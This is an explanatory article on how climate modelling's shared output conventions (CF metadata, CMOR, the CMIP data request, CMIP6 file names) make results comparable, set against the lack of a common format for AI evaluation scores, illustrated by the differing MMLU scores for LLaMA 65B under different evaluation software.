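# Shared output conventions in climate modeling and standard formats for AI evaluation results

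## Why do results need a common format before they can be compared?

A shared output convention is an agreement among independent groups on how to record their results, so that an outsider can read and compare them without asking the people who produced them. Climate modelling centres have worked under such agreements since the 1990s. The laboratories, institutes and companies that test AI systems have not settled on one, although they often publish scores for the same models on the same tests.

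Some mismatches between results come only from how the results are recorded. *Evaluation of native Earth system model output with ESMValTool v2.6.0* (Schlund, Hassler and colleagues, 2023) gives the global mean near-surface air temperature in one simulation as 287.14 kelvin. Another group could report the same state as 13.99 degrees Celsius. *The CMIP6 Data Request (DREQ, version 01.00.31)* (Juckes, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) lists both units among those used for the variables that climate centres deliver. A program that subtracts one file from the other without checking units will give a difference of 273.15 degrees, which is large enough that somebody will notice the error.

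Sign errors can be hard to spot. Sensible heat flux is the heat that moving air exchanges with the surface below it. DLR's *Properties of the parameter surface_upward_sensible_heat_flux*, a page in a database of the German aerospace centre, defines the quantity as positive when heat goes up. CEDA's *1.8 CF Standard Names*, from a British archive of environmental data, defines a downward version that is positive when heat goes down. Both definitions are legitimate, but if one centre reports 20 watts per square metre under the upward definition and another reports the same flux as −20 under the downward one, averaging the two without converting the sign gives zero, which is a plausible heat flux.

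In a well-known case in AI evaluation from 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that LLaMA 65B, a language model from Meta, scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper. The leaderboard was a public ranking run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Two groups had reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 per cent for the same model on the same questions, using different software to ask and mark them.

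### What a climate model produces

A climate model is a program that divides the atmosphere, ocean and land into cells and calculates how conditions in each cell change from one time step to the next. It outputs a large collection of arrays that give the value of each variable, such as temperature or rainfall, in every cell at every recorded time. In the simulation that produced the 287.14 kelvin figure, the cells were roughly 160 kilometres across.

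Without a shared format, each centre writes these arrays in its own way. Schlund and colleagues extended ESMValTool, a program for checking climate models against observations and against each other, so that it could read the native output of five models. For all five, they had to correct names and units. EC-Earth3, a European model, writes its ocean data in one file format and its atmosphere data in another. The output of EMAC, a chemistry and climate model, does not include total precipitation, so anyone who needs it has to add up large-scale precipitation, convective precipitation and snowfall. ICON, the German model that produced the temperature above, uses triangular cells, so its output must be interpolated onto a regular grid of latitudes and longitudes before it can be compared with most other data. Interpolation changed the global mean slightly, from 287.14 to 287.16 kelvin.

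Centres accept this work because they want to know where their models disagree. In a model intercomparison project, or MIP, researchers with a scientific question design experiments for many models to run. In an early example, the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP), every model simulates the recent past with prescribed sea surface temperatures and sea ice, so that differences between ocean models don't affect the comparison. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) brings together many such projects. Its sixth phase, CMIP6, included 23 MIPs and more than 200 experiments, and Juckes and colleagues describe thousands of output quantities from hundreds of simulations at each centre. That is too much output for researchers to sort out units and signs by correspondence.

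### What an AI evaluation run consists of

An evaluation run is a single test of one AI system on a set of tasks, under one set of settings. It has five parts, and changing any of them can change the score.

An evaluation result depends first on the model and how evaluators access it. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Every Eval Ever*, their proposal for a shared record of evaluation results, that the same trained model can give different outputs when different companies host it. The result also depends on the tasks, which on MMLU are questions with four possible answers, and on the scaffold, which is everything evaluators wrap around the model. For MMLU, the scaffold is little more than a prompt template. For an agent that repairs software, it is a set of tools and the logic for choosing when to use them. Sampling, the way the software draws an answer from the model, matters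 too. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software can take the most probable token or pick with some randomness, once or many times. Finally, a scorer turns the answers into a number.

An evaluation framework is software that packages most of these choices. The LLaMA dispute involved two frameworks, HELM from Stanford University and the lm-evaluation-harness from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, plus the original code from the Berkeley team that created MMLU. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how all three handled an MMLU question.

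The original code, HELM and the harness all put five worked examples before the question. Their prompts differed slightly, in that the harness left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices" before the options. Their scoring differed much more. The original code compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the most probable letter as the model's answer. HELM required the model to produce the letter as text. If the most probable next token was some other word, such as "Zygote" in Hugging Face's illustration, HELM marked the answer wrong, while the original code could still award the point. The January 2023 version of the harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together, by summing the log probabilities of their tokens, with an optional correction for length.

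Hugging Face ran all three on the same models. A selection of the MMLU scores, in per cent:

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

(The text of the post credits the 63.7 to the original code. Its table puts that figure under HELM, a tenth of a point away, and nothing hangs on the slip.)

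The order of the models changes with the software. LLaMA 65B leads under the original code and HELM but falls behind Falcon 40B under the harness. The gap between the harness and the original code also varies in direction. LLaMA 65B scored about 15 points lower under the harness, while GPT-NeoX, a model near the 25 per cent expected from guessing, scored seven points higher. Kelvin converts to Celsius by subtraction, and an upward flux becomes a downward one by a change of sign, but no such formula turns a harness score into a HELM score. Converting it requires going back to the individual questions and the model's probabilities, or running the test again. Hugging Face did not vary the wording and the marking separately, so its figures cannot separate their effects, though the close agreement of the other two codes makes the harness's whole-answer marking the more likely cause.

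EleutherAI's contributors later changed the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results* lists LLaMA 65B at 63.93. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) instead reran the test on the major models with the same five examples per subject and, except for Anthropic's Claude, the same prompts, then compared its scores with those the models' makers had reported. Rerunning works well for a cheap multiple-choice test but becomes expensive for larger collections. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in theirs would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding the extra cost of agents, repeated runs and failed attempts.

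### Storage, meaning and required content

A standard can specify how people store results, what those results mean, or which results people must produce. Climate science has a separate tool for each.

NetCDF is a file format for storing arrays of scientific data. A netCDF file can carry metadata, which is information stored with a result about what it measures and how it was produced. The University of Reading, in an introduction to climate metadata, compares data without metadata to a library whose books have no titles, author names or shelf labels. But netCDF does not standardise variable names, and Eaton, Gregory and colleagues (2025) write in *NetCDF Climate and Forecast (CF) Metadata Conventions* that the format "enables but does not require" self-describing data. Two centres can therefore open each other's files without an error and still not know what the other's variable "T" refers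 to. AI evaluators would have the same problem if they agreed only to save their logs in JSON, a common text format for structured data.

The Climate and Forecast (CF) conventions require enough metadata for a reader to know what each variable represents, its units if it has any, and the place and time of each value. A list of standard names identifies the physical quantities. Upward and downward heat flux have different names on that list, so software can tell them apart and flip the sign of one to compare them.

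AI evaluation has close parallels to the heat-flux problem, including perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is e^(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction error over the text and N is the number of tokens or words, depending on the evaluator. Batzner and colleagues show that Llama-2-7B, a later Meta model, gets 5.47 on one standard text when N counts tokens and 8.79 when it counts words, with the same L. Papers report both figures as "perplexity". A label in the record saying which count was used would be enough, since anyone who knows both counts can convert one figure into the other. The MMLU scores need a label too, but it could only warn readers not to compare them.

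Two climate centres could describe their files perfectly and still have no data in common, for example if one archived monthly rainfall and the other daily maximum temperature. The CF conventions are not meant to prevent this. Eaton and colleagues state as a design principle that the conventions let producers describe the data they wish to make and do not prescribe what they should make. CMIP prescribes this through its data request, which specifies the variables wanted from each experiment, how often models should record them and with what priority. An AI counterpart would be an agreed list of tests, settings and item-level outputs that every evaluator reports for every model.

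A fourth tool, the Climate Model Output Rewriter (CMOR), rewrites a model's output into the form that the intercomparison requires. It applies the other tools' requirements and adds none of its own. In practice, the tools' roles overlap slightly. Juckes and colleagues explain that where the format rules allow several options, the data request also selects the one to use for each variable.

### Comparable records of different experiments

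People can compare two results without a common format. Hugging Face did so by reading three code bases and questioning the LLaMA team, but that comparison covered only one test and a handful of models, and it filled a long article. Batzner and colleagues counted 31 reporting formats across 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Translating directly between every pair of these formats would take 465 translators, while translating each into a common format would take only 31. In climate modeling, once ESMValTool has converted a model's output to the CMOR form, analysis scripts written for CMIP data run on it without changes.

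A common format cannot make two experiments alike. Suppose that two files both hold air temperature, in kelvin, on the same grid, with faultless metadata, but one comes from an AMIP run with prescribed sea temperatures and the other from a projection of the next century with a simulated ocean. Software can subtract one from the other without raising an error, but the result will mix the difference between the models with the difference between the experiments. Eaton and colleagues claim only that CF lets users decide which quantities are comparable. Matching the experiments depends on the shared designs of the MIPs, and even CMIP6 achieves this only in part. Centres may choose which experiments they run and which variables they deliver, and Juckes and colleagues say that anyone who wants the same set from every model will not find it.

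The same holds for LLaMA 65B. Batzner and colleagues' repository keeps both scores as valid records, and the metadata shows that they come from different procedures. Readers can see that they should not compare one model's score under one procedure with another model's score under the other, but the 14.9-point gap between the two scores remains. Even a good record does not always show why two runs disagree. When the same team repeated some of HELM's published tests on its own machines and compared the results item by item, it found that the official records for Pythia, a family of open models, contained only empty answers on one reasoning test, all scored zero. The local runs produced actual answers, with low but nonzero scores. The team attributed the difference to the way the model had been served, but it concedes that in other cases missing details about serving can leave the exact cause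 unknown.

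## How do the CF conventions say what a number means?

CF grew out of two earlier sets of conventions for describing climate data in netCDF files. The Cooperative Ocean/Atmosphere Research Data Service (COARDS) sponsored one in 1995, which is known by the same initials. Jonathan Gregory, Bob Drach and Simon Tett wrote the other, called GDT. The COARDS conventions dealt with grids with separate axes for latitude, longitude, height and time, and required files to list those axes in a fixed order. They had no agreed names for physical quantities and no way to give the edges of a grid cell or record that a value was an average over the cell.

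Work on CF began in 2001, according to the CF website's FAQ, and version 1.0 came out on 28 October 2003. Eaton and colleagues list five original authors: Brian Eaton of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, Gregory of the University of Reading and the UK Met Office, Drach and Karl Taylor of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and Steve Hankin of NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency. They made every valid COARDS file a valid CF file, so nobody had to rewrite old COARDS files.

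Volunteers now maintain the conventions. Anyone may propose a change on GitHub, and it passes if no objection remains after a set period. CF Conventions' *CF Governance* lists a six-member governance panel and 16 people on the committees for conventions and standard names, and Gregory and Taylor still serve on both the panel and the committees. According to Eaton and colleagues, the community adds a feature only when existing users need it, prefers not to add a second way of doing the same thing, and tries to keep files from earlier versions valid. Version 1.1 did not appear until January 2008, but since 2020 there has been a release roughly every year. In July 2026, the project's home page, CF Conventions' *CF Metadata Conventions*, listed version 1.13 of 17 December 2025 as the latest release.

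The list of standard names has its own version numbers and changes more often than the conventions themselves. The University of Reading counted 2,072 names in version 14. The CMIP6 project later added 349 more, and the list had reached version 88 by 17 December 2024 (Alison, 2024, *Standard Name Table Release*).

### The header of a temperature file

A netCDF file contains variables, which are arrays of numbers, and attributes, which are short labels on those variables. CF leaves the names of the variables free. It standardises the names of the attributes and some of their values. A header for one year of monthly near-surface air temperature could look like this in CDL, a text notation for the contents of netCDF files:

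```
dimensions:
  time = 12 ;  lat = 96 ;  lon = 192 ;  bnds = 2 ;
variables:
  float tas(time, lat, lon) ;
    tas:standard_name = "air_temperature" ;
    tas:long_name = "Near-Surface Air Temperature" ;
    tas:units = "K" ;
    tas:coordinates = "height" ;
    tas:cell_methods = "area: time: mean" ;
  double height ;
    height:standard_name = "height" ;
    height:units = "m" ;
    height:positive = "up" ;
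  double time(time) ;
    time:standard_name = "time" ;
    time:units = "days since 1850-01-01" ;
    time:calendar = "360_day" ;
    time:bounds = "time_bnds" ;
  double time_bnds(time, bnds) ;
  double lat(lat) ;
    lat:units = "degrees_north" ;
    lat:bounds = "lat_bnds" ;
  double lat_bnds(lat, bnds) ;
  double lon(lon) ;
    lon:units = "degrees_east" ;
    lon:bounds = "lon_bnds" ;
  double lon_bnds(lon, bnds) ;
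// global attributes:
    :Conventions = "CF-1.13" ;
data:
  height = 2 ;
  time = 15, 45, ... ;
  time_bnds = 0, 30,  30, 60, ... ;
```

The variable's name, `tas`, has no meaning in CF, so another centre could call the same array `T2M` and still follow the conventions. The standard name identifies the quantity. Here it is `air_temperature`, which excludes the temperature of the sea surface, the ground or the sea water below. It does not define temperature itself, because CF Conventions' *Standard Name*, a chapter of version 1.0, leaves the definition of such fundamental quantities to the scientific literature. The `long_name` is free text for people to read, so software can't rely on it to identify the quantity.

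CF requires units for every variable that has a physical dimension. For example, a program can read `units = "K"` to determine that a temperature of 287 is in kelvin, not Celsius.

The standard name `air_temperature` applies to air at two metres and at ten kilometres. CF Conventions' *CF 2020 standard names presentation* (2020) explains that standard names deliberately leave out height, averaging and units because each has a place elsewhere in the file. Here, the line `coordinates = "height"` links the temperature to a separate coordinate variable whose single value is 2, in metres. The attribute `positive = "up"` means that this is a height above the surface rather than a depth below it.

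Describing time takes more lines. The first value, 15, means 15 days after 1 January 1850. The calendar line matters because some models simplify the year to twelve months of 30 days. In such a model, 1 January 1950 is day 36,000. A program that ignored the calendar line and used the real calendar would read day 36,000 as late July 1948.

The bounds give the extent of each interval or cell. The value 15 with bounds of 0 and 30 covers all of January, whereas with bounds of 14.5 and 15.5 it would cover a single day. Latitude and longitude have bounds for the same reason. Many programs assume that a grid point lies at the centre of its cell, but Eaton and colleagues say that this assumption does not hold in CF. If a file has no bounds, its users may not assume anything about the cell's size or where the point lies within it.

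Given the bounds, `cell_methods = "area: time: mean"` means that the number is an average over the whole cell and the whole month, not a reading at one point, a snapshot at midnight or the month's highest temperature. No line contains the word "monthly". Software infers that the average is monthly from the bounds and `cell_methods`.

The last attribute gives the version of CF that the file follows. A file that complied with CF 1.6 when written still complies with it, whatever later versions add.

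### Direction and substance in the name

The upward and downward heat fluxes described earlier differ in their standard names. In a file, the upward one would look like this:

```
  float hfss(time, lat, lon) ;
    hfss:standard_name = "surface_upward_sensible_heat_flux" ;
    hfss:units = "W m-2" ;
    hfss:cell_methods = "area: time: mean" ;
```

In this file, −20 can only mean that 20 watts per square metre go from the air into the surface. A separate direction attribute would also have worked, and CF uses one for vertical coordinates (the `positive` line above). The CF Conventions FAQ explains that for data variables, the community put the direction in the name because this makes the rules simpler to follow and the values easier to interpret. Some ocean data sets store depth as a negative number, and CF awkwardly allows their vertical coordinate to be named `depth` and marked positive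 upward, though the FAQ recommends the name `height`.

Longer names consist of phrases with fixed meanings, several of which appear in the definitions in CEDA's *Proposals for CF*. "Tendency of X" is the rate of change of X over time. "Due to" followed by a process means one term in a sum, so a change in cloud ice due to aggregation covers only that process. "Square of X" is useful because the order of squaring and averaging matters. If a current runs east at 1 metre per second for half the month and west at the same speed for the other half, its mean velocity is 0, and so is the square of that mean. The mean of the squared velocity is 1, and oceanographers need it to calculate the energy of eddies. They can't recover it from a monthly mean velocity, so CEDA's list includes proposals for squared velocities as separate quantities.

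### What a unit may contain

Each standard name has a canonical unit, such as the kelvin for air temperature. The unit in a file can differ from the canonical one but must be convertible to it. Juckes and colleagues give the example of a length whose canonical unit is the metre, for which nanometres and kilometres are acceptable but radians are not. CAPARDUS's *Ocean Data Dojo 2022 CF standard names* (2023), a training presentation, explains that software can convert equivalent units with UDUNITS, a library from Unidata, the organisation behind netCDF.

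Temperature needs an extra label, because a temperature and a difference between two temperatures convert differently. A temperature of 2 kelvin is −271.15 degrees Celsius, but a warming of 2 kelvin is also 2 degrees Celsius of warming. CEDA's definitions therefore strongly recommend an attribute called `units_metadata`, which marks a value as a temperature or a temperature difference.

Carbon researchers often write "kg C" for a mass of carbon, to distinguish it from a mass of carbon dioxide, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did in its 2013 report. Confusing the two gives an error of a factor of about 3.7, because 12 kilograms of carbon make 44 kilograms of carbon dioxide. CF still does not allow "kg C m-2 s-1" as a unit. The International System of Units already uses C for the coulomb, a unit of electric charge, so conversion software would not interpret it as carbon. A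 kilogram is also the same unit whether it measures carbon or water. In the CMIP6 request, 248 variables share the unit kg m-2 s-1, including fluxes of carbon, water and nitrogen.

The substance goes in the standard name instead. In the phrase "A expressed as B", B is a constituent of A, and the value counts only B. A flux of carbon dioxide "expressed as carbon" is thus the mass of the carbon alone, in plain kilograms. Juckes and colleagues kept the familiar notation in the variable's title, where people would see it but it wouldn't affect software. For example, the title for respiration by soil organisms under grass ends with "as Carbon Mass Flux [kgC m-2 s-1]".

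### What the averaging line records

The most common `cell_methods` entries in the CMIP6 request are "area: time: mean", which applies to 492 variables, and "area: mean where sea time: mean", which applies to 438. The first averages over the whole grid cell and the second over only the sea, so they can differ along coasts. If sea covers a quarter of a cell, and the monthly mean surface temperature is 288 kelvin over sea and 280 over land, then 282 kelvin is the correct value under the first entry and 288 under the second.

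For a flux, the line also determines which area to multiply by to get the total. If the sea part of that cell loses 40 watts per square metre, the total heat loss is 40 watts per square metre times the area of the sea. Multiplying by the area of the whole cell gives a figure four times too large.

An average over ice can use one area for the sum and another for the division. If ice 2 metres thick covers half the sea in a cell, its mean thickness is 2 metres "where sea_ice" but 1 metre "where sea_ice over sea", because the second mean divides the same volume of ice by the whole area of sea. A researcher who wants to know how hard it is to break through the ice needs the first mean. Multiplying the second by the area of sea gives the volume of ice.

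The operations are listed from left to right in the order the producer applied them. The monthly mean of daily maximum temperature has the entry "area: mean time: maximum within days time: mean over days". This variable has the same standard name, unit and height as the temperature in the header above, but in most places it is several degrees warmer. Software that checked only the name and unit would treat the two as the same quantity.

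The order of averaging becomes a difficulty when the region changes over time. For example, ice might cover a whole cell at 250 kelvin in one month and a tenth of it at 270 kelvin in another month of the same length. Averaging over the ice in each month and then over the two months gives 260 kelvin. Averaging over all the ice in both months together gives about 252, because the cold month had ten times as much ice. Juckes and colleagues report that the CF community needed a long discussion to settle how `cell_methods` should express a time average over a changing region.

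### How the community agrees on a name

A scientist who needs a new standard name opens a public issue on GitHub, where anyone can comment. Each entry in the table must have a canonical unit and a description. Reviewers try to keep the name consistent with existing ones and no more specific than necessary, because a very detailed name would seldom be useful to anyone else. Once people agree on a name, there is a seven-day wait before it becomes final. At a meeting in January 2025, the committees asked whether to extend the wait to three weeks (CF Conventions, 2025).

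CMIP6's planners proposed 552 new standard names, and Juckes and colleagues report that reviewers accepted 349. Reviewers rejected a name when existing terms, sometimes combined with other attributes, could describe the quantity. For example, rain that falls on crops can use the ordinary precipitation name if `cell_methods` restricts the average to "where crops", a term from CF's separate list of surface types. This keeps the list short and lets a search for precipitation find the crop data too. It also means that the standard name is often only part of the description, so people who read only that name in the header will group together data that differ. The 349 accepted names still make up 36 per cent of the names in the CMIP6 request, so the older list had left out much of what modellers wanted to report.

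The process depends on a few people's time and on scarce funding. The minutes of a December 2025 meeting mention a backlog of unanswered proposals (CF Conventions, 2025). An automatic label that alerted moderators to them had stopped working, because GitHub disables such functions after 60 days without activity in the code. CEDA, which provides the editing system for the names, lacked money more than time, and the governance panel was discussing how to fund the work. CEDA's page lists 217 proposals under discussion.

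Some delays occur because the thing being described is hard to name. At the December meeting, members also discussed a request for names that would cover water anywhere, including seas, lakes and estuaries. They thought "water" was too vague, "water body" was likely to produce clumsy names, and "terrestrial water" was too narrow. They confirmed that the editing system could take about 1,000 new names at once, but recommended that people request names only as they need them.

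### What a valid file can leave open

CF often accepts more than one way of writing the same fact. The 2-metre height mentioned above is a single value outside the array, but a producer could also give the temperature array a fourth dimension of length one and put the height there. Eaton and colleagues treat the two as equivalent in the right context, but a script that expects three dimensions may fail on four.

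The CF data model, which Hassell and colleagues published in 2017, helps people reason about such cases by separating what a data set contains from how netCDF stores it. Its central element, the field, is an array together with everything needed to interpret it, including its axes, coordinates and cell methods. Two files that store the height differently can therefore yield the same field, and a program that works with fields can handle both in the same way. The conventions now include the model as an appendix, and the people who write new rules use it to keep them consistent with old ones. The model helps only people whose software implements it. For CMIP6, the data request narrows the options beforehand, and centres can use CMOR to write files in the requested form.

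This flexibility has made CF large. In *CF Convention workshop 2026 @ ECMWF*, a message to developers of mapping software, Snow (2026) describes CF as a convention for one software community that can get complex because it covers all of that community's uses. He would prefer that a wider standard include only a few simple features.

CF also does not require a standard name, the attribute that most helps to make data comparable. Version 1.13 strongly recommends a standard name or a long name, but makes both optional because COARDS did not require them. A variable called `x` with the unit K and valid coordinates can therefore comply with CF, although nobody outside the centre that wrote it could be sure whether it holds the temperature of air, soil or sea. An intercomparison has to require standard names in its own rules.

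Many standard names carry further conditions in their descriptions. For one group of biological quantities, for instance, the description requires the file to have another variable naming the organism. In 2020 the CF checker, a program that tests files against the conventions, did not test such conditions. Juckes and colleagues thought this left the status of the conditions ambiguous, and a discussion about what to require was still open. They wrote their own consistency checks for the CMIP6 request, which confirm, for example, that a variable described as a time mean has a time dimension with bounds.

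The attributes also could not express some distinctions. CF could record that a value is an average over sea ice but had no formal way to identify which sea ice variable had served as the mask, so the CMIP6 request puts the variable's name in a comment inside `cell_methods`. In a handful of cases, two different variables ended up with the same formal description. For example, the upward infrared radiation in a model's atmosphere has the same formal description as the radiation calculated for an atmosphere with four times as much carbon dioxide. Only the descriptive text separates them, so a program that compared just the standardised attributes would find no difference.

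## How does CMOR put a model's output into the common form?

The Climate Model Output Rewriter, or CMOR (pronounced "see more"), is a library of functions that removes most of the choices CF leaves open, for one project at a time. Programmers at each centre write a conversion program that reads their model's output in its original form and calls CMOR to write the new files.

*Climate Model Output Rewriter (CMOR)* (Taylor, Doutriaux and Peterschmitt, 2006) gives a sample program for an imaginary centre. The centre's model stores eastward wind as `U`, air temperature as `T`, and latent heat flux, the heat that evaporating water carries from the surface into the air, as `LATENT`. The model counts this flux as positive when it goes down, whereas CMIP counts it as positive when it goes up. CMIP also uses different names for the three variables, `ua`, `ta` and `hfls`, so the program begins with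 a list that pairs the centre's names with CMIP's. Someone who knows the model has to write this list, because CMOR cannot determine what `T` holds.

### From Fortran to version 3.16

Karl Taylor, who co-wrote the original CF conventions, and two co-authors documented the first version of CMOR in July 2006. It was a Fortran 90 library that accepted only grids with separate latitude and longitude axes. Centres with rotated or irregular grids had to map their data onto such a grid first. CMOR could convert units only if the centre had also installed the UDUNITS library.

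Doutriaux then rewrote CMOR in C, with interfaces for Fortran and Python. *Climate Model Output Rewriter (CMOR)* (Doutriaux and Taylor, 2009) describes this second version, which was ready in time for CMIP5, the fifth phase of CMIP. This version made UDUNITS compulsory, accepted irregular grids and gave each file a unique tracking number.

Version 3 moved the project's specifications from plain text into JSON. The release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Climate Model Output Rewriter* describe version 3.1.0 as an update for CMIP6 and version 3.10.0 as an update for CMIP7, the next phase. The current release, 3.16.0, came out on 21 September 2026.

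The Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison (PCMDI) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory develops CMOR with US Department of Energy funding. Like the list of standard names, the software depends on very few people. Ecosyste.ms' *Climate Model Output Rewriter*, a page of statistics on the project's code, lists three contributors in the latest year, one of whom made about 95 per cent of the changes.

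### One heat flux, step by step

A Python program that converts the latent heat flux for CMIP6 needs nine calls to CMOR:

```
cmor.setup(inpath="Tables", netcdf_file_action=cmor.CMOR_PRESERVE)
cmor.dataset_json("my_simulation.json")
cmor.load_table("CMIP6_Amon.json")

time = cmor.axis("time", units="days since 1850-01-01",
                 coord_vals=t, cell_bounds=t_bnds)
lat  = cmor.axis("latitude", units="degrees_north",
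                 coord_vals=y, cell_bounds=y_bnds)
lon  = cmor.axis("longitude", units="degrees_east",
                 coord_vals=x, cell_bounds=x_bnds)

flux = cmor.variable("hfls", units="W m-2", axis_ids=[time, lat, lon],
                     positive="down", original_name="LATENT")
cmor.write(flux, data)
cmor.close()
```

The call to `setup` specifies the folder that holds the project's tables and how CMOR handles existing files. With `CMOR_PRESERVE`, the default, the program stops if a file of the same name already exists. Other settings overwrite the old file or add to it. The programmer can also choose which errors end the run. According to the current user guide, *CMOR* (Doutriaux, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), only severe errors do so by default, but a stricter setting stops the program even for minor ones. A centre that keeps the default can therefore produce a finished file without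 anyone having read the warnings in the log.

Next, `dataset_json` reads a file in which the centre describes the simulation, including the institution, model, experiment, calendar and run number. This description applies to every variable written from that simulation. CMOR compares several of the entries with the project's lists of permitted values, and since version 3.6.0 it has raised an error if the model's description is not registered. If the simulation branched from an earlier one, the centre must identify that parent run and give the time of the split in both simulations.

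The call to `load_table` loads the specifications for monthly atmospheric variables. If CMOR can't find the table, it raises an error.

Each `axis` call must match an entry in the project's tables. If a model stores latitudes from north to south and the project requires south to north, CMOR reverses both the axis and the data. Values along an axis must only rise or only fall. Longitudes of 170, 180 and 190 are fine, but 170, 180 and −170 cause an error, even though 190 and −170 are the same meridian.

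CMOR checks that each time value lies within its bounds and then replaces it with their midpoint. For example, if a centre dates its January average to the end of the month, with a value of 30 and bounds of 0 and 30, CMOR writes 15, which matches the date from a centre that uses the middle of the month. Recent versions also raise an error if the spacing of the times doesn't fit the variable's frequency, for example if a program passes daily values for a monthly variable. CF allows some calendars that CMOR doesn't support. If a program uses one of these, CMOR stops with a message to use a more common calendar, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of cmor3_documentation*.

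The programmer specifies the units and direction of the centre's own data in the call to `variable`, and CMOR looks up what the project requires and converts the data. Here the data are positive downward and `hfls` must be positive upward, so CMOR multiplies every value by −1. Taylor and colleagues made the `positive` argument compulsory for vertical energy fluxes and a few similar quantities because CMOR has no other way to determine which direction the model uses.

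CMOR automatically converts units whenever UDUNITS can, such as Celsius to kelvin or hectopascals to pascals. But some models store a heat flux as the total energy since the last output, in joules per square metre. Converting that to watts per square metre requires dividing by the number of seconds between outputs, so there is no fixed conversion factor. CMOR returns an error, and the programmer has to do the division first.

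The table can supply facts that are missing from the data. For example, a centre can pass near-surface air temperature to CMOR as an array indexed by longitude, latitude and time, and CMOR will add the height of 2 metres. If the model calculates its temperature at 1.5 metres instead, the programmer must override the table, or the height in the file will be wrong.

Finally, `write` passes the numbers to CMOR, which puts the dimensions in the required order, converts the numbers to the required type and replaces the centre's code for missing data with the project's. CMOR raises an error if the array contains NaN ("not a number"), the value that a failed calculation produces. Each output file holds one main variable from one simulation, so a researcher can download rainfall data without the other variables.

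CMOR records what it did, including changes of sign, scale and order, in the file's `history` attribute. It stores the centre's own name for the variable in `original_name`. Someone who opens the finished file can see that `hfls` was originally named `LATENT` and that its sign has changed.

CMOR does not interpolate, so the centre has to do any interpolation before calling it. For example, many atmospheric models calculate on levels that follow the terrain, while a MIP may request temperature at fixed pressures. Different centres may use different methods to convert between them. The table can list the accepted pressures, but it does not control how the centre obtains the values at those pressures.

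### Tables and controlled vocabularies

The program above contains no standard name, cell methods or description for the flux. They come from the project's table. The main parts of the CMIP6 entry for `hfls` are:

```
"hfls": {
    "frequency": "mon",
    "modeling_realm": "atmos",
    "standard_name": "surface_upward_latent_heat_flux",
    "units": "W m-2",
    "cell_methods": "area: time: mean",
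    "long_name": "Surface Upward Latent Heat Flux",
    "dimensions": "longitude latitude time",
    "type": "real",
    "positive": "up"
}
```

CF makes the standard name optional, but a centre that uses CMOR gets it automatically from a shared table entry, so nobody has to type the name and risk misspelling it. The WGCM Infrastructure Panel, which coordinates CMIP's technical infrastructure, explains in *CMOR and MIP tables* that each version of the data request produces a new set of these tables. The tables are not part of CMOR, so other projects can use the software with their own.

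A separate file holds the controlled vocabularies, which are lists of permitted values for things like institutions, models and experiments. To take part in CMIP6, a centre must register its name and its model's name, and the maintainers then update the file. Without such lists, one centre's files could give its model as "BCC-ESM1" and others as "BCC ESM 1" or "bcc_esm1", and a search for one spelling would miss the rest. For some attributes, the file gives a pattern instead of a list. A run label, for instance, must consist of four particular letters, each followed by a whole number.

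The vocabulary file also lists the global attributes a project requires, which describe an output file as a whole. The centre supplies some, such as the institution, model and run number. CMOR takes others from the tables or generates them, including the frequency, creation date, CMOR version and tracking number. Since version 3.7.0, it has also filled in attributes from the model's registered entry, so the centre doesn't have to repeat them.

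Doutriaux and colleagues tell CMIP6 users to edit only their own description of the simulation and to leave the tables and vocabularies unchanged. If a centre changed the units in its copy of a table, CMOR would write files in those units, and they would no longer match other centres' files.

CMIP7 moves some of a variable's description into its label. Each variable has a "branding suffix" with four parts, covering time, vertical position, horizontal position and area, and CMOR checks each part against a separate list. This short code can show, for example, whether a value is a monthly mean or a mean over sea only. CMIP6 users had to look up such distinctions in `cell_methods` or the coordinates.

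### How to read a CMIP6 file name

In 2006, CMOR named files by only the variable and the table, so every model's near-surface temperature file was named `tas_A1`. Taylor and colleagues warned users never to put files from two models or two experiments in one directory. The 2009 version created a directory tree for the institution, model, experiment and run, but a file copied out of its directory could still lose any of these details that its name didn't repeat.

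A CMIP6 name identifies the data wherever the file is. DKRZ's *ATMODAT Standard Compliance Checker*, a tutorial from the German Climate Computing Centre, uses data from this directory in the CMIP6 archive:

```
CMIP6/AerChemMIP/BCC/BCC-ESM1/hist-piAer/r1i1p1f1/AERmon/c2h6/gn/v20200511/
```

The file name takes most of these labels in a different order and adds the period. For monthly data from January 1850 to December 2014, it is:

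```
c2h6_AERmon_BCC-ESM1_hist-piAer_r1i1p1f1_gn_185001-201412.nc
```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `c2h6` | The variable, here the amount of ethane in the air |
| `AERmon` | The table, here monthly variables for aerosols and chemistry |
| `BCC-ESM1` | The model, from the Beijing Climate Center |
| `hist-piAer` | The experiment, a simulation of the historical period with pre-industrial aerosol emissions |
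| `r1i1p1f1` | The run |
| `gn` | The grid, here the model's native one |
| `185001-201412` | The first and last month |

The directory also gives the MIP that designed the experiment (AerChemMIP, on aerosols and chemistry), the institution, and the date of this version of the data.

Centres often run the same experiment several times with the same model, and labels such as `r1i1p1f1` distinguish the runs. The number after `r`, for realization, separates runs that differ only in their starting conditions, all of which are equally reasonable. Because weather is chaotic, these runs soon have storms in different places, and researchers compare them to see how much of a result is due to chance. The number after `i`, for initialization, changes with the method used to start the run, for example if a centre tries two ways of starting a forecast from ocean observations. The number after `p`, for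 physics, marks closely related versions of the model.

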